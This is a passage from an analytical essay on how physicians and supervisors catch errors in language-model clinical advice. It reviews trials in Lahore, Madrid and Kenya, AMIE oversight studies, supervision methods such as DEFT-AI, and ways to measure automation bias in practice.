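In the first Lahore trial, physicians with flawed advice scored 14 points lower than those with error-free advice. The follow-up had no group with error-free advice, so it's unknown how much of the loss from flawed advice was offset by the 7.6-point gain from the warnings. That loss may have differed from the 14 points in the first trial, because the follow-up used ChatGPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4o and required at least 10 hours of training instead of a 20-hour course.

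Some of the gain may have come from reassuring ratings that persuaded physicians to accept sound advice they would otherwise have rejected, rather than from preventing errors caused by bad advice. A third group with error-free advice and no warnings would have allowed a direct comparison between the loss from errors in the advice and the gain from the ratings.

The trial's error rate also made a red light unusually informative. Half the recommendations were wrong, which is much more than a hospital would tolerate. Suppose that the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. Here is what would happen with 1,000 recommendations:

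| Share of advice that is wrong | Red light, advice wrong | Red light, advice right | Chance that a red light is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

If the model erred 2% of the time, six out of seven red lights would be false alarms. Physicians might start to ignore the lights, and the trial's single session of about 75 minutes was too short to show whether they would.

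### Errors that all the models share

Other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than an error a model makes on its own. A model that reads a case with a planted error will often reach a different diagnosis and rate the advice poorly. Even GPT-5.1 could do this, because it might never have made the mistake it was rating.

When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistakes, something in the case has misled it, such as an unusual form of a common disease, and this may also mislead other models, which learned from much of the same text. GPT-5.1 would presumably also rate its own answer highly. If it and one other model each rate a wrong diagnosis at 98%, and ChatGPT's usual accuracy is again 90%, the third model has to rate the diagnosis below 74% to turn the light red. If all three make the same mistake, the light will probably stay orange or even turn green.

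Models do not always make the same mistakes. Wang and Redelmeier found different biases in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. But the value of a second model depends heavily on how often current models fail on the same patients, which a trial with planted errors can't measure.

The simulations in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* come closer, because the errors arose naturally when simulated patients pushed a model toward their own mistaken beliefs. Having one model question the patient and a separate reasoning model make the diagnosis restored most of the lost accuracy, while rewording the model's instructions helped little. The reasoning model may simply have been better at diagnosis, in which case a hospital could get the same benefit by using that model from the start. No physicians took part, so the simulations don't show whether a physician would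 listen to the second model.

A second model might also do better if it diagnosed the case from the patient's record alone, without reading the first model's answer. In the ALS case, this would keep the first model's fluent argument, which includes an electromyogram, from influencing the second diagnosis. Software could then warn the physician whenever the two diagnoses differ.

### What a senior doctor can ask

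A senior doctor can question the physician as well as the model's advice. In the New England Journal of Medicine review *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin propose a way to do this with trainees. They worry mainly that trainees who hand their reasoning to a model may lose skills, never develop them, or learn the model's mistakes. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers.

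Their method is called DEFT-AI, after its steps: diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on using AI. A summary by HealthManagement, *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, describes what the supervisor asks at each step. With a resident who proposes ALS for the patient in Lahore, the conversation might go like this:

1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks how the resident put the findings together and arrived at a list of diagnoses. Then come questions about the model: which one it was, what the resident typed, whether any follow-up questions tested the answer, and whether the answer added to the resident's reasoning or replaced it.
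2. **Evidence.** The resident gives the findings for and against ALS, and explains what is known about the model's reliability and limits. A supervisor who asks to see the electromyogram will discover at this point that there isn't one.
3. **Feedback.** The resident reflects on what went wrong, such as passing over the eyelids, and the supervisor responds to that.
4. **Teaching.** The supervisor fills the gaps, which may be in neurology, in the use of the model, or both.
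5. **Recommendation.** They agree on how to use AI next time. For risky or uncertain decisions, the resident should give the model limited tasks and keep the critical judgments. For routine, well-defined work, the resident can go back and forth with it throughout.

Supervisors can easily forget to ask what the resident typed, but the answer can reveal that the model was echoing the resident's own guess. If the message was "weakness and trouble swallowing, is this ALS?", the model's agreement is weak evidence for that diagnosis. *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides from the Ochsner health system, suggests also asking where the resident's reasoning differed from the AI's and which of them was right. A resident who can't name any difference may not have had an opinion before consulting the model. Supervisors can check this by asking the resident to work through the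 next case without AI.

All of this depends on the supervisor knowing that the resident used a model. The Ochsner slides warn that if seniors never discuss AI, residents use it "badly — and privately". UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) acknowledges that the supervisor may also know less about these tools than the trainee. But the supervisor can still ask about the missing electromyogram and the drooping eyelids, because those questions are about the patient.

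Time is a harder problem. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models in emergency medicine education* that supervision in emergency departments is uneven and that feedback is often late or brief, because senior doctors also have to keep patients moving. On a busy shift, a supervisor will not go through five steps of questioning for every patient. They could save the questioning for decisions where a mistake would be hard to reverse, but they would then have to decide which cases are risky before hearing much about them.

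Abdulnour and colleagues propose DEFT-AI but did not test it. Other studies suggest that trainees need this kind of help, but don't show that DEFT-AI provides it. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that students early in medical school gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not seem able to tell whether it was helping or misleading them. They suggest discussing such cases with faculty afterward. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomized 111 novice students and found that misleading AI explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it.

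A supervisor could also measure how well a trainee catches errors. *From authoring to editing* proposes this for AI-written visit notes: after a simulated appointment, the trainee checks the AI's note for false statements, omissions and findings attributed to the wrong person. Because the supervisor knows what happened in the appointment, the exercise can test whether the trainee notices omissions, which trials of planted errors mostly don't test.

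### A tutor that asks for reasons

The best evidence for questioning trainees comes from the experiment with medical students in China, in which an AI questioned them. According to Bihorac, Fan and colleagues (not the Fan of the emergency medicine review) randomized 496 students and analyzed results for 389. On a single test case a week later, 24.6% of the students whose AI had at first only asked for their reasoning were right, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the AI from the start and 9% of those without AI. Bihorac concludes that leaving a learner alone with a hard case taught no more than handing over the answer.

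The results are imprecise. Even if the 389 students were split into only three equal groups, each would have had about 130, and the gap between the two AI groups would be about 13 students, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 20 points. Smaller groups would widen that interval. The gap between the questioning AI and no AI is harder to attribute to chance. But 107 randomized students are missing from the analysis, and if weaker students dropped out of one group more than another, the comparison would be misleading.

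Still, the experiment suggests that good questions help even when no senior doctor asks them. On a night shift, a hospital could have software ask, "What do you make of the drooping eyelids?" But the experiment measured what students had learned a week later, not whether a question stops someone from following wrong advice at the time, so it does not show that this would protect the patient.

### Doctors who review an AI's finished consultation

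In another arrangement, the AI interviews the patient and a senior doctor approves or edits the result, with no junior doctor in between. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using a version of AMIE, Google's language model system for medical conversations.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and described their symptoms by text chat. AMIE asked the questions, then wrote a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. AMIE was not allowed to give the patient individual medical advice during the chat, and a second model checked each message for such advice before it was sent. Two comparison groups did the same job, one of early-career primary care physicians and the other of nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

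Twenty primary care physicians then acted as reviewers. They had a median of 12 years in practice, had supervised others before, and did not know whether a person or an AI had conducted the interview. They could read the whole chat, edit any part of the note, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after editing.

| Who interviewed the patient | Top diagnosis right (automated rating) | Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | Editing improved the diagnoses |
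|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% | 4 of 60 cases |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 63.3% | 93.3% | 10 of 60 cases |
| Early-career physician | 53.3% | 80.0% | 12 of 60 cases |

Raters judged that editing made AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 cases and left them about the same in 43, so reviewers made a diagnosis worse about three times as often as they improved it. Reviewers improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often, probably because those had more room for improvement. This fits Emanuel and coauthors' prediction that a physician's check will add little to a strong model's work and may make it worse.

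But the raters may have been judging something other than medical quality. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, which a rater might prefer to see. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters had different readers in mind, such as the patient, the next doctor or the insurer. The raters never scored an unchanged note twice, so some of the 13 declines and 4 improvements may be ordinary variation in scoring. The change in the quality of the diagnoses and plans was not statistically significant overall.

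Reviewers were useful in ways this score doesn't measure. AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as people's notes did, and Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected them. In one case AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Reviewers also often added tests or called for more urgent care. But the raters judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, and in most cases they thought the reviewer had not edited the note properly.

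Physicians spent about 40% less time on review than they had on full consultations by text in an earlier study. A hospital would be tempted to save more time by having reviewers skim, but the study doesn't show what they would miss, because it included no planted errors and no group of notes deliberately sent out without review.

A study of actual patients suggests something similar, though it can't show what physicians did with the advice. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined virtual urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, where an AI system made recommendations before the physician decided. epocrates' *AI excels in virtual urgent care decision support* (2025) reports that the AI and the physician agreed in 56.8% of 461 visits. Raters considered their recommendations equally good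 in 67.9% of visits, the AI's better in 20.8% and the physician's better in about 11%.

Those figures compare two sets of recommendations and only partly describe how well physicians review an AI, because some physicians may never have opened the AI's recommendation. A physician who prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic without seeing the AI's advice didn't overrule it. If every physician had read the recommendation, the figures would mean that physicians worsened it in about 96 visits and improved it in about 52.

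Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE on real patients under much closer supervision. One hundred patients of a Boston primary care clinic chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A board-certified physician watched each conversation live and could stop it, for example if AMIE was about to cause harm. No supervisor stopped a conversation, but they spoke up in three, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

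None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or needed emergency care. Because every conversation had a live supervisor, the study shows that supervision was feasible, but not that it made patients safer.

The treating clinicians received AMIE's transcript and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 surveys they said they had not had a chance to look at them. Raters who did not know the source judged the clinicians' diagnoses and AMIE's similar in quality, and the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Most clinicians had seen AMIE's list, so their diagnoses were not independent of it. Nobody counted how often they changed a diagnosis for better or worse.

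### Supervisors can be biased too

A senior doctor who reads the model's argument may find it as convincing as the junior doctor did. Experience gives only partial protection. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists more than half the time. A supervisor may also be less careful than a doctor working alone, because the resident and the model already agree. But their agreement adds no evidence for the diagnosis if the resident took it from the model.

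One reply to this objection is that supervisors should judge the case before they see the model's answer. The Boston clinic happened to come close to this arrangement. Residents there had to settle their plans with an attending physician, but only the resident received AMIE's transcript, because nobody could predict which attending would be available. An attending could therefore hear about the patient without having read AMIE's list, although a resident could have passed on AMIE's suggestions when presenting the case. The study did not examine whether those attendings caught more mistakes.

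Most supervisors learn about a patient from the resident, whose choice of facts can lead them to the model's diagnosis even if the resident never mentions it. To form an independent opinion, the supervisor has to read the chart or see the patient, which takes much longer than listening to a two-minute summary.

Independence also has a cost, because a supervisor who hasn't seen the model's answer will disagree with it more often when it is right. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Residents accept 40 of the wrong ones and 800 of the 900 right ones. A senior doctor then reviews the accepted ones:

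| | Senior reads the model's answer first | Senior judges the case first |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to wrong diagnoses | 20 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Objects to right diagnoses | 16 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Net gain if the senior always prevails | 4 | −8 |

The numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that a senior doctor who objects to a wrong diagnosis knows the right one. But the example shows that a better-protected supervisor can do worse overall if the higher-ranking doctor wins every disagreement.

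The result changes if a disagreement leads to another look at the patient or a further test. Let *q* be the share of disagreements that end with the right diagnosis. The net gain is 20*q* − 16(1 − *q*) for seniors who read the answer first, and 32*q* − 40(1 − *q*) for those who judge first. Judging first is better once *q* exceeds two-thirds. For the patient in Lahore, the antibody result alone might settle the diagnosis. Without a quick test, the senior and the resident may have to treat the disagreement as a sign that neither should be sure.

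A supervisor who judges first should also wait before sharing that judgment. Bihorac worries about losing the chance to hear what residents would have worked out on their own. A resident who hears the supervisor's diagnosis may drop the model's opinion and adopt the supervisor's, and then nobody finds out whether the resident could have caught the error.

### The same wrong advice, with and without a supervisor

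No trial has given physicians the same wrong advice with and without a supervisor. One that did could have residents work through cases with a model that is wrong in, say, 15% of them, including some errors it made on its own. The researchers would randomly assign each resident to one of four arrangements:

- nobody reviews the resident's decision
- a panel of models rates the advice, as in the follow-up Lahore trial
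- a senior doctor reviews the decision after reading the model's answer
- a senior doctor studies the chart first, then hears the resident's decision and reads the model's answer.

The main outcome would be the accuracy of the final decision, reported separately for cases with right and wrong advice. If unsupervised residents are right in half the cases with wrong advice, each group would need about 170 such decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65%. That is about 57 residents per group if each saw three such cases. The trial would also need many different seniors, since a few unusually good ones could make supervision look better than it is.

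The seniors should have no more time than on an ordinary shift. Testing residents without a model as well, both with and without a senior, would show whether seniors catch a model's errors as readily as a resident's own.

Researchers should record each resident's decision before and after the review. Residents who know that a senior will check their work might take more care because they expect questions, or less because they expect the senior to find any mistakes. If they take less, the senior could catch many errors and still leave patients hardly better off than if the resident had worked unsupervised.

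## Do the experimental findings hold in clinics?

Nearly all the evidence on how physicians respond to a language model's mistakes comes from vignettes, which may exaggerate the bias. A physician who doubts that the patient in Lahore has ALS can't ask her to look up for a minute to see whether her eyelids droop further, phone the laboratory about the electromyogram, or see her again in a week. The researchers also chose errors that sound plausible and put them in half of the advice. Nobody suffers if the answer is wrong, so a physician near the end of a 75-minute session may accept the advice without checking it.

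Other features of these experiments could hide some of the bias. The participants are volunteers who know that someone will mark their answers, and some probably suspect that part of the advice is wrong. They also have no patients waiting. Errors in the advice are rarer in a clinic, which may encourage automation complacency.

Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. A few studies are closer to clinical practice, but most of them measure something slightly different from how physicians respond to wrong advice.

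### Talking to a simulated patient

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians in Madrid each hold 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. The physicians asked questions, requested simple examination findings and submitted up to three diagnoses. A commercial assistant, also built on GPT-4o, listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the researchers randomized whether the physician saw them. The researchers planted no errors, but the assistant was still wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations, partly because the cases were deliberately difficult.

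| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the physician's three | 105 of 140 (75%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong one | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's right one | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The totals in the last row come from subtraction. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, showing physicians the suggestions raised their agreement with wrong diagnoses by 17 percentage points (confidence interval −3 to 37, P = 0.09). This suggests over-reliance, but it could be due to chance.

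Most other studies have no equivalent of the column for hidden suggestions. Without it, the researchers could have reported that physicians followed wrong advice 57% of the time. But physicians made the same mistake as the assistant 40% of the time when its suggestions were hidden, so most of the matches would probably have happened anyway. The mistakes may not have been independent, though, because the assistant had only the information that the physician's questions had brought out. A physician who pursued the wrong disease would have led the assistant toward it too.

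Seeing the assistant's suggestions raised physicians' agreement with them by about as much when they were wrong (16 points) as when they were right (18 points). If a larger study found the same, it would mean that physicians barely filter the advice. The physicians in this study had no access to the references they would normally use to check a suggestion. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

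### Sending replies that a model has drafted

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to messages that patients send through online portals. A physician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it, usually without anyone else checking it.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician handled 18 invented messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Afterward, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

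According to epocrates, physicians sent 35 to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Since 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, they must have edited roughly another 30% of the flawed drafts but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of checking would therefore overestimate how well its physicians checked the drafts.

The simulation had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it doesn't show how many errors physicians would have made without the drafts. Its error rate of four in 18 was also high. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes an earlier study in which 7% of drafts would have been unsafe if sent unedited. At that rate, if physicians sent every draft and missed two-thirds of the dangerous errors, about 5% of replies would be unsafe.

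*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that physicians in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all of those they did use. One reason may be that the drafts were not very good. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context. Obvious faults like these give physicians a reason to read drafts carefully.

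### Advice during real visits in Kenya

The most direct evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Clinical officers are not physicians, and they may benefit more from a model but have less of the knowledge needed to reject its bad advice.

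In 2024, Penda added a button to its medical record software that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits in which a clinician had pressed the button. The reviewers judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). The clinician's final notes reflected that advice in 67 of these visits (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. In one case, a clinician prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic on the model's advice. Follow-up found that none of the potentially harmful advice had injured a patient.

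Agweyu and colleagues found that when the model gave beneficial advice, clinicians reduced a risk in their original notes 22% of the time, in 118 visits. They concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

Inertia could produce the same figures. In 62% of visits, clinicians changed nothing after reading the advice. In a later audit of the 37 most serious cases, most of the problems with the advice were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing appears to have followed such advice but to have rejected good advice, so even clinicians who never read the advice could seem to prefer harmful advice.

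For the same reason, 42% is not the clinicians' resistance rate. A resistance rate covers only cases where the clinician was right at first, and many of these clinicians had made the mistake before the model endorsed it. The review is better evidence that the model failed to correct clinicians than that it misled them.

### A model that reviews decisions in the background

Penda redesigned the tool in early 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends the record to GPT-4o. A green check mark means the model found no problem, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern before continuing. The clinician therefore decides first, but the model reads that decision before responding.

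*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this version in 39,849 visits. Penda and OpenAI collaborated on the study, which OpenAI funded. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to see the alerts. For the other half, the model's responses were recorded but not shown. Outside physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which group each visit came from.

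Clinicians who saw the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about six fewer diagnostic errors and seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. The raters had only the written record, and the software prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

The alerts had little effect at first. In both groups, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

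This measure counts every alert that a clinician overrules as a failure, but some alerts are wrong. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final response on the diagnosis was red and in 21% of visits where it was green. Clinicians under pressure to clear red alerts may give up some correct diagnoses, and those who trust the green check mark will miss some errors. The exact percentages are uncertain because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

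*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the same tool that followed from April to July 2025, with 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

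An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial:

| Panel's rating of the model's advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed partly | 573 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow | 232 |

The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts gave neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of these cases involved advice that the panel thought sound. As in the dermatology study, clinicians seem to have lost more by neglecting good advice than by following bad advice.

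This doesn't contradict the Lahore trial, where wrong advice was common. When a model's serious warnings are usually right, clinicians have few chances to follow a wrong one. The panel also reviewed only red alerts, so it didn't examine errors that the model had passed with a green check mark.

### Specialists who read a chatbot's referral

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model chatbot called PreA in two busy hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes before their appointment, then wrote the specialist a referral report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients, seen by 111 specialists, to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it.

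Appointments averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. With so little time, one might expect them to adopt the reports' conclusions without much thought.

Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a specialist's notes came from a visit with PreA or without it. It failed, with an F1 score of 0.57 (P = 0.81). The F1 score combines the share of notes labeled "PreA" that came from PreA visits with the share of PreA notes that the classifier found. Because about two-thirds of the notes came from PreA visits, a coin toss would also score about 0.57. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes also did not differ significantly between visits with and without PreA.

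Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the model's content. It is good evidence that they did not copy the reports, although the trial made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone. But it does not show how specialists respond to wrong advice. If a report had misled the specialist in 3% of PreA visits, only about 17 of the 576 PreA notes analyzed would have contained the resulting mistakes, and each mistake might have been different. A classifier that looks for features common to PreA notes would be unlikely to detect them.

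The reports and the specialists' notes gave the same diagnosis in 67% of PreA visits. They rarely disagreed, because in most of the other visits the specialist had written no diagnosis. The agreement could mean that both were right or that specialists followed the report. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to have PreA interview the control patients too and hide those reports from their specialists, much as the Madrid study hid its assistant's suggestions.

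### Skill without the model

Regular use of AI might also make physicians less accurate on their own. This would weaken their oversight even if their attitude to the model's advice stayed the same, because they can only resist the model's errors if they would have been right without it.

The main evidence concerns image-reading AI in colonoscopy. Sánchez cites a study in which endoscopists working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterward, a drop of about one-fifth. But the study compared two periods rather than randomized groups, so a change in patients, staff or workload could explain some or all of the drop.

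Endoscopists may still do better overall with AI. In a randomized trial that Sánchez also reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. When the AI fails, though, a clinic could do worse than it did before adopting it.

It is unclear whether this applies to language models, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a perceptual skill that may fade differently from knowledge of which diseases cause drooping eyelids. Clinicians at Penda who saw the model's alerts may even have learned from them. Over the 11 weeks of the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the model's first response to any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among these clinicians, but stayed at 45 to 50% among those who didn't see the alerts.

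Those clinicians may have become better at medicine, or just better at writing notes that the model didn't flag. They still had the tool, so the figures do not show how they would do without it. After several months, Penda could test this by using its shadow mode to hide the alerts from a random half of the clinicians for a few weeks and having outside physicians rate the care. Clinicians who had never used the tool would be a comparison group.

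### Measuring the bias in live use

A hospital can't plant errors in advice about real patients. It has to wait for the model to make its own mistakes and identify them afterward, which it could do as follows:

1. The software selects a random sample of cases and asks for the physician's diagnosis before it shows the model's answer.
2. The model answers from the patient's record, without seeing the physician's diagnosis.
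3. The physician reads the model's answer and makes a final decision.
4. Some weeks later, a reviewer who has seen none of these answers establishes the diagnosis from test results, specialists' opinions and the course of the illness.

The hospital can then calculate adoption and resistance rates in the same way as in the dermatology study. The difficulty is that few cases bear on resistance. If the physician is right and the model wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 recorded cases provide only about 50. With a true resistance rate of 65%, the hospital's estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it couldn't tell a rate of 55% from one of 75%. The margin widens as the model improves:

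| Cases where the physician is right and the model wrong | Number in 1,000 recorded cases | Margin of error for resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | ±13 points |
| 2% | 20 | ±21 points |
| 1% | 10 | ±30 points |

A large network could collect more cases quickly. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so a 10% sample would yield 1,000 recorded cases in about ten days. Monitoring individual physicians is much harder. Penda's clinicians who had the tool saw a median of 395 visits each during the study. Even if the software had recorded a first answer at every visit, each clinician would have had only about 20 cases that could be used to measure resistance. If a hospital ranked its physicians on so few cases, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

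Changes over time are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 65% to 55%, a hospital would need about 370 relevant cases from each period. At the 5% rate, it would have to record roughly 7,500 cases per period to get that many. By then, it may have switched to a newer model and have to start again.

The right diagnosis is also hard to establish, because many illnesses in primary care clear up before anyone confirms what they were. Physicians also order tests based on what they suspect. If the physician agrees with the model's diagnosis of ALS, the physician may never order the antibody test that would have revealed myasthenia gravis. Reviewers should examine some cases where the two diagnoses matched and request further tests when the record leaves the diagnosis in doubt.

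Reviewers' mistakes would also distort the rates. Suppose that among 1,000 cases, only the physician is right in 50 and only the model is right in 150, and that adoption and resistance are both 60%. If reviewers get one in ten of these disagreements backward, they credit the physician correctly in 45 of the 50 cases and wrongly in 15 of the 150. Physicians kept their answer in 27 of the 45 and 6 of the 15, so the measured resistance rate is 33 out of 60, or 55%. In the other 9 of those 15 cases, physicians accepted the model's right answer but would be counted as accepting an error.

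Asking physicians for a first answer may also change how they respond to the model. The hospital should compare final accuracy in the sampled cases with final accuracy in similar cases where the software didn't ask for a first answer. If the accuracies differ, the measured rates don't apply to ordinary use.

A hospital could test whether the model biases its physicians by running it on every case and hiding its answer in a random half, as in the Madrid study. It would then compare how often physicians make the same mistake as the model with and without seeing its answer. If the true rates were 57% and 40%, as in Madrid, the hospital would need about 130 wrong answers from the model in each half to detect the difference. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, that means about 1,300 visits in each half. Patients in the hidden half would lose any benefit from the advice, so the best time to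 do this is during a gradual rollout, when some physicians don't have the model yet.
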